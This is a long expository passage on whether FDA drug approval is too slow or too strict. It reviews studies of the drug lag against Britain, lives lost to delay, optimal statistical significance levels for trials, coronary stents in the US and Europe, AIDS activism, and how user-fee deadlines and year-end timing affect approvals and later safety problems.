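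Practolol shows how hard such a list is to interpret. It had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than propranolol, the beta blocker available to Americans, so it suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol. But about 1,000 people in Britain later claimed that practolol had injured them, and according to Gieringer, its side effects came to light only after 250,000 patient-years of use. The FDA had not rejected the drug, because nobody had submitted it for approval. Wardell's method counts practolol as a loss to American patients, though they may have been better off without it.

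A slowdown in discovery could explain why there were fewer drugs, but not why an existing drug reached Britain before the United States. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, took the drugs discovered in American laboratories and later sold in Britain, and checked when each one reached the American market.

| Introduced in Britain | Number of drugs | In the US earlier | In the US the same year | In the US later | Not in the US |
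|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 57 | 38 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| 1963–65 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1966–68 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1969–71 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 1972–74 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

In the first three years, 6 of the 57 drugs came to the United States late or not at all, compared with 18 of the 28 in the last three. Some of those 18 may not have reached the United States yet when Grabowski and Vernon published in 1977. Companies had also moved some of their early testing abroad. Before 1966, a group of 15 large American firms ran the first human tests of nearly all its new compounds at home, but by 1974 it was running about half of them abroad.

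The comparison with Britain can also help estimate how much the law slowed discovery, which is a harder question. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used British firms as a control group in their 1978 paper. They measured how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market at home per dollar of research. Britain began reviewing new drugs for safety in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. If scientists were running out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made everyone nervous, British firms should have become less productive too.

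This measure fell between 1960–61 and 1966–70 to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and about a third in Britain, so the American slowdown was about twice as severe. Grabowski and colleagues then made a more careful estimate by assuming that without the 1962 law American productivity would have fallen by 15 per cent a year, as it did in Britain. They estimated that the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise. Peltzman had attributed the whole decline to the law.

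If anything, the estimate is probably too low, because regulation was also holding back the control group. Britain was tightening its own rules in those years, and British firms wanted to sell in America. The larger weakness is that the British figures cover only two years before the law. Later evidence from Britain still supports the main finding. In the early 1970s, once Britain required proof of efficacy, productivity fell by more than half there, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

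Schmidt had argued that only unimportant drugs were disappearing. The sales figures partly support him. The number of new drugs fell by two thirds between 1957–61 and 1967–71, but their combined sales in the first three years after launch fell by only 40 per cent, so the average new drug was selling better than before. However, the total market was growing, and new drugs' share of it fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent, which is too large a drop to explain by the loss of unimportant drugs alone.

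### Gieringer's count of lives

At the 1973 hearings, an FDA witness said he could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, avoided this problem by counting the casualties from unsafe drugs and from delayed approvals.

Gieringer asked medical experts how much of the fall in deaths from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. The total was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, or an improvement of roughly two to four per 100,000 each year over the 27 years. If every drug had arrived a year later, the death rate would have been higher by that amount in every year. In a population of about 200 million, that means 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade. The FDA reportedly took an average of 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs. After adjusting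 for those delays and for doubts about whether to include tuberculosis, Gieringer estimated that 21,000 to 120,000 lives were lost per decade.

To estimate how many lives caution saved, he listed every drug accident since 1950 with at least 100 deaths or disabling injuries. Three were far larger than the rest. They involved clioquinol, a diarrhoea drug that left thousands of Japanese crippled or blind; a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere; and thalidomide. Most of the victims lived in countries with looser rules than America's. He used the difference in casualty rates to estimate that the FDA's strictness spared the United States about 5,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade, or 10,000 at most. He credited the agency with averting only the thalidomide accident, and suspected luck even there, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments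 failed to reveal the danger.

Even Gieringer's lowest figure for delay is twice his highest figure for accidents. But the delay figures assume that patients start to benefit on the day a drug is approved. Drugs for high blood pressure, which account for much of the total because they prevent strokes, were underused for more than a decade after approval, until a public education campaign. Gieringer concedes that earlier approval might have changed little for those patients, though he thinks FDA limits on labelling made the problem worse. Most of the drugs behind his estimate also reached the market before 1962, when reviews were short. His range is therefore a projection of the deaths later delays might cause if drugs kept improving at the old rate, not a count of people who died.

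He also used different baselines, comparing the FDA with no review at all when he estimated delay and with foreign regulators when he estimated accidents. This matters little. GAO had found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster, and applying his method to that gap gives roughly 16,000 to 114,000 lives. His omissions are more serious, and they bias the comparison in both directions. He left out people harmed by taking a useless drug in place of a good one, and every benefit of new drugs except avoided deaths.

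His example of timolol shows how much the estimated death toll depends on the date from which the delay is counted. In November 1981 the FDA approved this beta blocker for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a published study showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. The delay led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths if counted from the study, and 45,000 to 70,000 if counted from 1974, when Wardell thought there was already clinical evidence that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. The larger figure is right only if the evidence in 1974 was good enough to act on, which the two sides dispute. Doctors could have prescribed propranolol in the meantime, since it was already on sale, but many were reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA had not approved.

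### Slow generics and a fast vaccine

In a paper published in its final form in 2022, Mulligan looked for cases where the harm from delay is easier to see. One is generic drugs, the copies that other companies may sell once a patent has expired. Doctors already know from years of use whether the original works, so holding up a copy protects patients from very little. Yet in 2015 the median generic took 42 months to get through the FDA. An FDA analysis found that the first generic sold for only 6 per cent less than the brand, but the discount reached 48 per cent with two generic makers and 56 per cent with three.

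In 2017 the agency began giving priority to generics that would face few competitors, and approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Cheaper copies help buyers but also reduce the reward for inventing a drug, so Mulligan built a model to weigh the two effects. In the model, the first generic leaves society slightly worse off, because the cost of getting it approved uses up most of the gain and the lower profits discourage invention. Later generics bring a net benefit. He put the total gain between 2012 and 2020 at about 1 per cent of the drugs' revenue under patent. He read Peltzman's estimate of the net cost of the 1962 law as about 8 per cent of the industry's revenue.

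Fear of another thalidomide is unlikely to explain a three-year wait for approval of a generic version of a familiar drug. The FDA had thousands of applications pending and said it lacked money for reviewers. Mulligan adds that faster approval would have taken money from the makers of the original drugs. So a long, costly delay can occur even when nobody is very worried about approving a dangerous drug.

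His other case is the Covid-19 vaccines. He calculated that a six-month delay would have cost the United States about $470 billion, assuming 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per life. That value is low because so many of the dead were old or already ill. A second method, which counts both the deaths that would still have occurred and everything people gave up to avoid infection, gives between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion.

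Both sums assume a vaccine that works, but nobody knew that it worked until the trial results came in. The six months are also hypothetical. The FDA authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Moderna settled the design of its own. The drug industry's trade association had called 12 to 18 months the best case. The episode shows that the agency could move fast, but not why it did. Officials would have hurried in a pandemic whether they weighed both errors fairly or expected the public to blame them for every week of waiting.

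Mulligan describes a harm that the earlier studies left out. People who cannot get a product look for substitutes, and often nobody has to show that the substitutes are safe. His main example is school closures while vaccines were unavailable. He also cites the painkiller OxyContin, which the FDA had replaced in 2010 with a version harder to crush. Several studies concluded that many users then switched to heroin and illegal fentanyl.

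### Where the lag stands now

The United States no longer trails. In 2004 the FDA was already the fastest of six leading regulators, at about 400 days, when Canada's took more than 900, according to RAPS (2015), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals. The others have since caught up. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, which times these agencies every year, covered 2015 to 2024 in a recent analysis, and RAPS reports its latest medians:

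| Regulator | Median approval time for new active substances (days) |
|---|---|
| Japan | 290 |
| United States (FDA) | 356 |
| Canada | 363 |
| Australia | 369 |
| European Union | 430 |
| Switzerland | 444 |

These medians suggest that a company that applied everywhere on the same day would hear from Japan about two months before it heard from the FDA, and from the European Union about two and a half months after. Clarivate notes that Japan's regulator was historically the slowest of the big three, but by 2016 it had been the fastest for three years running. Most companies apply to the FDA first, though, so American patients often get a new drug before Japanese patients do, despite the FDA's longer review. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, now tracks other regulators' approvals as a percentage of the FDA's and treats a low figure as a sign that a country is falling behind.

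The FDA's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025*. Peltzman thought companies would have introduced 41 a year without the 1962 law, though the categories are not identical. China may now approve more than the FDA. An EFPIA chart for 2021 to 2025 appears to show that China's regulator approved 296 new active substances, the FDA 253 and the European Union 231, out of 647 in all.

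This evidence does not prove that the FDA's pace is now right, because regulators that take about as long as one another could all be too slow or too hasty. Review times also leave out the years of trials before a company applies for approval, and the 1962 law raised costs most in those trials.

### From a lag to a biased official

If a law requires an extra trial that takes two years, and reviewers who care equally about both errors apply it faithfully, patients will wait two years longer than patients in a country without the law, even though fear played no part in the delay. Crout, of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, made this defence in 1974. He admitted that some drugs available only abroad offered real gains, which the agency had denied the year before, and called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws".

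The defence explains part of the lag but not all of it. The law changed only once, in 1962, but the average approval time rose in stages, from 7 months before the change to 14 in 1964 and 27 from 1967 on. New regulations and a growing workload could account for some of that, but officials' choices clearly mattered too. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff told Seidman that one man had had the power to block them. Senior managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970 under the same statute, and by 1974 Wardell, until then a critic, testified that the agency had improved markedly.

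Yet the man who blocked the heart drugs does not fit the theory of unequal blame well. His colleagues said that he distrusted whatever drug companies told him and believed there were enough drugs on the market. An official with those beliefs would have reason to reject drugs even without the threat of a hearing. The managers who overruled such officials also seem to have acted on their beliefs. A government investigation reported in 1977 that they had pushed aside medical officers who treated the industry as an adversary, in some cases unlawfully. It found that the industry did not control the managers, who simply believed the agency should approve drugs more readily.

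Unequal blame may have made Congress too cautious when it wrote the 1962 drug law. Seidman argues that legislators favour victims they can see, just as a country will spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on making mines safer. If that preference shaped the law, reviewers could apply it without bias and still refuse drugs that would benefit the public on balance. Protecting reviewers from hearings and bad press would then change little, because the excess caution would come from the law's standard of proof.

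## Whether the FDA's standard of proof is too strict

Economists and statisticians have also tested the standard of proof. They put numbers on the harm from each error, as in the threshold formula, calculate which standard would minimize total harm, and compare it with the FDA's. If fear of blame had made the whole agency too cautious, its standard should be stricter than the best one for nearly every product.

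A useless drug can look helpful in a trial by chance. The significance level is the maximum probability that a regulator allows for such a drug to pass, usually 2.5 per cent for each trial.

### Weighing the errors by the burden of disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best significance level for trials of drugs against 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They first scored each disease for severity, using a method explained in an earlier version of the paper (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). The score adds a year's deaths to the health that living patients lose through disability, then divides the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. A score of 0 means no loss of health, and 1 means that everyone dies. The same calculation for harm caused by medical treatment gives 0.07, which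 they use as the harm per patient of approving a useless drug with side effects. For the harm per patient of refusing a drug that works, they use the disease's severity score.

They also count harm during the trial itself. Some volunteers may be taking a useless drug, and every extra volunteer delays an effective one for everybody else. Assuming that half of all drugs entering trials work, they choose the size of the trial and the significance level together. The 2015 results include these:

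| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best significance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.15 | 1,905 | 4.3 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2 |
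| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 2,447 | 1.1 |

Twenty of the 25 best levels are above the usual standard of 2.5 per cent and five are below it, so the standard looks too strict for most of these diseases and too lax for a few milder ones. The 2019 version gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

For pancreatic cancer, a trial with 1,027 patients in each group produces a score that averages zero for a useless drug and about 2.8 for a modestly effective one. Luck typically moves the score by about 1 in either direction. If approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one did equal harm, the regulator should approve drugs that score above 1.4, halfway between the two averages. But rejecting an effective drug does ten times as much harm (0.71 against 0.07), so the threshold should fall to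 about 0.6. A useless drug will beat that score 28 per cent of the time.

The usual 2.5 per cent level puts the line at 1.96. Suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 effective ones in trials of this size. At 1.96, the regulator approves 25 of the useless drugs and refuses 191 of the effective ones, so the harm is 25 × 0.07 + 191 × 0.71, or about 137. With the lower line, it approves 279 useless drugs but refuses only 12 effective ones, and the harm falls to about 28.

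The finding that the FDA is too lax about milder diseases is weaker than it looks, because it depends on running very large trials. With 2,414 patients in each group, a prostate cancer trial detects nearly every effective drug even at a strict significance level. A more conventional trial has 1,345 in each group, which gives an effective drug a 90 per cent chance of passing at the usual level. For a trial of that size, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula puts the best level for prostate cancer at about 4 per cent, which is looser than the usual one.

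*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) says the FDA normally requires either two successful trials or one with a much stronger result. A useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials at the 2.5 per cent level, and the paper puts its chance of passing the single trial at 1 in 200. Both standards are stricter than the best level for any of the 25 diseases.

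In practice, the FDA uses its discretion to accept a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients who have few other treatments, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication. Its real standard for pancreatic cancer is therefore probably looser than the official one, though none of these calculations measures by how much. The conventional error rate still has a strong influence, however. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence about a drug. The first design method the guidance proposes is to match the conventional error rate, as a commentator complained in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

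Some of the inputs are crude. The severity score averages over everyone with a disease, so a drug for men dying of prostate cancer gets the same low score as one for men with early tumours. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If 60 per cent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best significance level would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, and a regulator using it would approve about half of the useless ones.

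Critics of the FDA quickly took up the 2015 paper. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for a free-market foundation, cites it to support the claim that the agency is far too conservative. A Mercatus Center policy paper cites it to support the claim that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious. But the calculation doesn't address officials' motives. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to accuse regulators of being too cautious or too lenient without specifying the burden of disease.

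### Small chances of large losses

The economist Charles Manski criticizes the conventional standard without assuming how likely a drug is to work. Researchers commonly design medical trials so that an ineffective treatment has a 5 per cent chance of passing and an effective one has a 20 per cent chance of failing. *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski 2019) applies these rates to an imaginary cancer. Patients live for one year on the existing treatment and would live for either four months or five years on a new one.

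He defines the regret from each error as its chance multiplied by the length of life lost. Wrongly adopting the new treatment would lose eight months, and 5 per cent of that is about 12 days. Wrongly rejecting it would lose four years, and 20 per cent of that is nearly ten months. The convention therefore allows a higher chance of the more harmful error. If the researchers swapped the two error rates, the regret would be about seven weeks for wrong adoption and ten weeks for wrong rejection, so the larger regret would be a quarter of what it is under the convention.

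Manski chose numbers with a large possible gain and a small possible loss. If the new treatment might instead shorten patients' lives by four years or lengthen them by eight months, the conventional error rates would be better than the swapped ones. But he also reports a more general comparison, from work with Aleksey Tetenov, in which the two treatments could have any success rates. With 145 patients in each group, a doctor who chose whichever treatment did better in the trial would have an average success rate at most about 1 percentage point below that of the better treatment. A doctor who followed a conventional test could fall 5 points below it. The test does worst when the new treatment raises the success rate by about 8 points, because it rejects such a treatment roughly 60 per cent of the time.

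Tetenov (2014) reports in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that, to justify the conventional 5 per cent level on these terms, a regulator would have to count a loss from false approval 102 times as heavily as an equal loss from false refusal. A 1 per cent level would require a weight of 970. A weight of three, closer to the loss aversion psychologists find in ordinary people, would justify a level of 34 per cent. Even an official who bore nine times as large a share of the blame for false approvals as for false refusals would not be cautious enough to choose 5 per cent. Tetenov therefore looked for another reason to keep the level low.

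### Keeping useless drugs out of trials

Manski's calculation takes the treatment as given, but companies choose which drugs to test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $1 billion. A company would then gain, on average, by testing a drug it knows to be useless if the drug had more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. In general, a regulator can make such trials unprofitable on average by keeping a useless drug's chance of passing below the trial's cost divided by the revenue expected from approval.

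The FDA has a very large number of drugs to keep out. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every one they take into Phase III, the large final trials before approval. In their example, only 1 per cent of companies have a promising drug, and success pays 100 times the cost of a trial. If the significance level is set just below 1 per cent, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3 per cent of approved drugs are useless. At 1 per cent, the other companies run trials too, and the share of approved drugs that are useless rises to more than 90 per cent.

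This is a serious objection to a 28 per cent level for pancreatic cancer. At that level, a company facing a $50 million trial could profit from testing a useless drug if it expected approval to bring in more than about $180 million. Fewer than half of the drugs in trials would then be effective. If only one in ten were effective, Montazerhodjat and Lo's own formula would give a best level of about 4 per cent.

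Deterrence alone does not justify a significance level of 2.5 per cent, however. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) estimates that a level of around 15 per cent would be enough to deter companies from testing ineffective drugs in an average Phase III trial.

Bates and colleagues use the same incentives to argue that regulators can often be less strict without approving too many useless drugs. A company that spends $50 million on a trial for a chance at $1 billion in revenue must believe it has at least a 5 per cent chance of approval. If a useless drug can pass only 0.5 per cent of the time, then no more than a tenth of approvals can be useless drugs. In general, the useless share is at most the significance level multiplied by revenue and divided by trial cost. Individual companies may misjudge their drugs, but the limit holds for the industry as long as companies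 are not losing money on trials overall.

They would let useless drugs make up as much as a quarter of approvals, on the ground that false refusals usually do more harm, and they cite Isakov and colleagues for the relative costs. This means setting the level at a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to revenue. For a $50 million trial the results are:

| Revenue if approved | Level that keeps useless drugs to a quarter of approvals | Most that could be useless with two trials | Most that could be useless with one strong trial |
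|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.25% | 1.25% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.125% | 12.5% | No guarantee |
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Bates and colleagues conclude that the FDA should loosen the two-trial standard for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion. For the rare drug worth $100 billion, even two trials are too weak a deterrent, because a company could expect to make $13 million by testing a useless drug. This advice can conflict with the calculation based on disease burden, which may favor a loose standard for a drug that treats a common and deadly cancer because the patients are so ill, even if the drug would make enough money to call for a strict one.

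Their model assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one after approval. Insurers may refuse to pay for a useless one and patients may sue, so the real share of useless drugs is probably below the limits in the table. Estimates of trial costs also range from $20 million to $291 million. At the top figure, one strong trial would limit the useless share to about 17 per cent for a $10 billion drug, instead of giving no guarantee.

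A company that dislikes risk needs better odds before it will pay for a trial, so its decision to run one is stronger evidence that the drug works. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) extend the model to such companies in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* and obtain a tighter limit on false approvals. Take a company with $100 million that values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion. It would need about a 23 per cent chance of approval to stake $50 million on a $1 billion drug, while a company indifferent to risk would need 5 per cent. Requiring one strong trial would then keep useless drugs to about 2 per cent of approvals instead of 10. A very large company can absorb a failed trial, so its decision to run one is weaker evidence that the drug works.

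### Coronary stents in the United States and Europe

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents under two different regulatory standards from 2004 to 2013. Stents are small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery. The FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomized trial. In the European Union, private certifiers checked safety and performance, and a smaller, cheaper trial was normally enough.

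European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. But American doctors knew more about the stents they had. The typical American stent had gone through trials with 1,313 patients before it went on sale. Only a fifth of European stents had published results, and the typical trial total for those was 280 patients.

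To find out whether the extra testing was worth anything, Grennan and Town studied European hospitals' use of stents that were then in American trials. Use of these stents rose and became steadier as the trials went on, as you would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Stents sold only in Europe showed neither change, although doctors had been about equally uncertain about both groups at the start. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from everyday use, since nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

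They then built a model of doctors' choices to weigh the better information against the delay and the cost of trials, which they put at $1.6 million a month. The best policy was to require at least 16 to 17 months more testing than Europe did, which would have raised the total benefit to European patients and firms by 3 to 7 per cent. They could not statistically distinguish the American requirement from the best one. Europe also benefited from American strictness, since the benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 per cent if the United States had dropped its testing to the European level.

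Grennan and Town, like Peltzman, inferred a product's value from what buyers chose, but they also checked their estimates against clinical results. Stents with higher estimated value tended to have lower rates of repeat procedures in trials. Their result covers only the extra proof of effectiveness, because both regulators required evidence of safety. It also leaves out any effect on early research. Applying it to the United States means assuming that American doctors choose and learn much as European doctors do.

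Stents may also be an unusually good case for long trials. Older models already worked well, and the average quality of new ones did not improve over the decade, so patients lost little by waiting. In the model, the best trial length increases as existing treatments improve, but patients with pancreatic cancer have no comparable treatment to fall back on. If doctors could learn as much from monitoring stents after approval as from trials, at no extra cost, regulators could approve stents sooner, and the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 per cent.

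### Whether the FDA is too cautious across the board

For drugs, these calculations mostly suggest that the formal standard is too strict, especially where patients are dying and have no good treatment. But the size of the gap varies widely. The best significance level for pancreatic cancer is 11 times the usual one, while for prostate cancer it is somewhat above or below the usual one, depending on the size of the trial. For the most lucrative drugs the standard may be too weak, and for stents it was about right. Applying one conventional significance level to very different products would produce this pattern, but a general fear of approving bad products would not produce it by itself.

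Montazerhodjat and Lo trace that number to industrial quality control, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm than withholding a drug from dying patients. So fear of blame did not create the convention, though it may help preserve it. An official who approves a drug at 2.5 per cent can say she followed normal practice, but one who approves at 28 per cent has to defend her own judgement if the drug fails. The calculations cannot test this, because they compare rules, not individual reviewers' decisions.

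## How deadlines, organised patients and scandals change drug reviewers' decisions

If reviewers are cautious because bad approvals make news and delays do not, then patient protests and public deadlines for each decision should speed approvals up by drawing attention to delay, and a scandal over a dangerous drug should slow them down. The FDA has experienced all three since the late 1980s, while the 1962 standard of proof has formally stayed in force.

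### AIDS patients and the rules they helped to change

AIDS made the victims of slow drug approval visible. Many patients in the 1980s were young men who lived in the same few cities, knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for and expected to die within a year or two. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators led by the activist group ACT UP besieged the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some held cardboard tombstones with slogans blaming the agency for AIDS deaths, and police arrested about 180 people.

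By then the agency had shown it could hurry. In March 1987 it approved zidovudine (AZT), the first AIDS drug, less than four months after the application arrived. The main trial had ended early because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. Given that evidence, a reviewer who cared only about patients would have approved it just as fast.

The FDA made lasting changes to its rules. From 1987 companies could supply promising unapproved drugs to seriously ill patients outside trials. In 1988 the FDA offered to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase II trials, without waiting for the larger Phase III trials. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, under which a company need only show an effect on a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as the number of immune cells in an AIDS patient's blood, and must confirm the benefit afterwards. Activists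 had asked for these changes, but the White House's deregulation task force, under Vice President George Bush, had also requested the 1988 procedures.

Researchers cannot separate the effect of protest from the effect of a lethal disease with no treatment by studying a single epidemic. Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) compared many diseases, using 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came sooner when the disease's richest patient organisation had more money and when the news media covered the disease more. The number of organisations had a less consistent effect. The blame account predicts the findings on money and coverage, but diseases with greater need also tend to attract more of both, and a rich patient group can pay for research that gives reviewers better evidence. The study therefore gives clearer evidence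 that organised patients got faster decisions than of why they did.

Not every activist was pleased with the result. One AIDS advocate said "We have arrived in hell," complaining that toxic drugs had reached patients without rigorous data on whether they worked. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) quotes the remark from a history of the FDA.

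### A deadline with money attached

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made delay visible for every drug, whether or not its patients had organised. Companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted a target of acting on 90% of applications by a fixed date. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a real advance over existing treatment, and 12 months for standard drugs, reduced to 10 after 1997. The old 180-day limit had carried no penalty, but if the FDA missed the new targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees when the law came up for renewal.

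Schmidt had complained that Congress noticed only bad approvals. The user-fee law gave officials a reason to fear delay too. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see at once when the agency misses a deadline, and the budget cut follows quickly, whereas the damage from a poor approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear.

The median time to approval for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and for priority drugs from 14 to about six, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser. They also cite the economist Mary Olson, who found that the share of new American drugs launched first in the United States rose from 28 per cent before the law to 50 per cent after 1997. Fear of missing deadlines does not explain all of the faster reviews, because the fees also paid for staff. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey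 and colleagues, 2019) reports that Olson attributed a substantial part of the improvement to those extra resources.

Staffing does not explain when approvals came, though. Extra reviewers would speed up every application, but they would give the agency no reason to approve so many drugs in one particular month. Carpenter and colleagues took 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month, relative to a common baseline:

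| Deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority drugs, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard drugs, 12 months (1993–97) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard drugs, 10 months (after 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The peak for standard drugs moved when Congress moved the deadline, and before 1992 there was no peak in these months. Approvals rose again about three months after each deadline. This is probably because the FDA can extend a review by three months when a company submits major new data, so late approvals also seem to follow a deadline.

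### Why a deadline should produce more false approvals

*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) adds a deadline to Carpenter's model of an agency that can wait for more evidence, and gives the agency a bonus for approving a drug in time. In the earlier example, with an approval payoff of 50 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the agency would accept damage to its reputation of up to 5 a year. A bonus of 20 raises that limit to 7. A drug that would damage the agency's reputation by 6 a year can therefore be approved on the last day of the review but not on the day after.

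Once the deadline passes, the agency goes back to its stricter standard. A drug that fell short of the looser standard just before the deadline will also fall short of the stricter one just after it, so approvals stop for a while, roughly as they do in the FDA's figures. The bonus adds approvals without causing the agency to turn away any drug it would otherwise have approved. Some of the added drugs are good ones that would have waited longer and others are bad, so the rate of false approval can only stay the same or rise.

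In Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations, increasing a small bonus barely affects false approvals, but the same increase within a narrow middle range raises them steeply. A legislature could therefore toughen the penalty for lateness several times without visible harm and wrongly conclude that the next increase would be safe.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that only an approval earns the bonus. The FDA meets its actual target by either approving or refusing an application, so a reviewer who runs out of time could simply refuse. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company and puts the agency's reputation at much less risk. Schmidt's account of the incentives therefore implies that deadlines should produce hasty refusals. If they produce hasty approvals instead, something else must be pushing reviewers to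 approve.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) suggests that drug regulators are under pressure to approve. Politicians and journalists judge them by how many drugs they approve, and commissioners boast of the number. Refusing a drug brings immediate protest from the company and sometimes from patients, while the injuries from approving an unsafe one usually come to light years later. If this is right, a reviewer working to a deadline faces more blame in the short run for refusing a drug than for approving it, even if approving an unsafe drug would be worse for her in the long run.

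### Whether the rushed drugs were more dangerous

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. Carpenter acknowledged errors in the data, said the agency's records contained errors too, and stood by the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that, in the corrected data, the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result.

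The 2012 study used a larger set of 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label, were 3.3 times as high. These estimates are imprecise. Given the standard errors, the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 32.

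Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm comes from the last steps of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. If they are right, many of the rushed drugs deserved approval but went on sale with poor instructions.

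In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the 2012 study's data and added factors it had left out. The link between deadlines and safety problems was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also argued for the FDA in 2008, so neither side in this dispute is disinterested. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The rest are a small and unusual group, which also weakens the comparison. Some were easy cases, and others had problems that delayed them and brought extra scrutiny.

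Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this argument by studying deadlines that no law imposes. Between 1980 and 2016, 15 per cent of American drug approvals came in December, about twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rise at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in America or Europe. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an annual quota would not explain the December increase. Cohen and colleagues think that officials want to finish pending work before these dates.

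Drugs approved in December later drew about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, though the estimate for the United States alone falls just short of statistical significance. Drugs that were due for a decision in December, based on when the companies applied, did not draw more reports, so it is unlikely that companies were timing their weaker applications for the holidays. December approvals also drew more reports per drug in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month.

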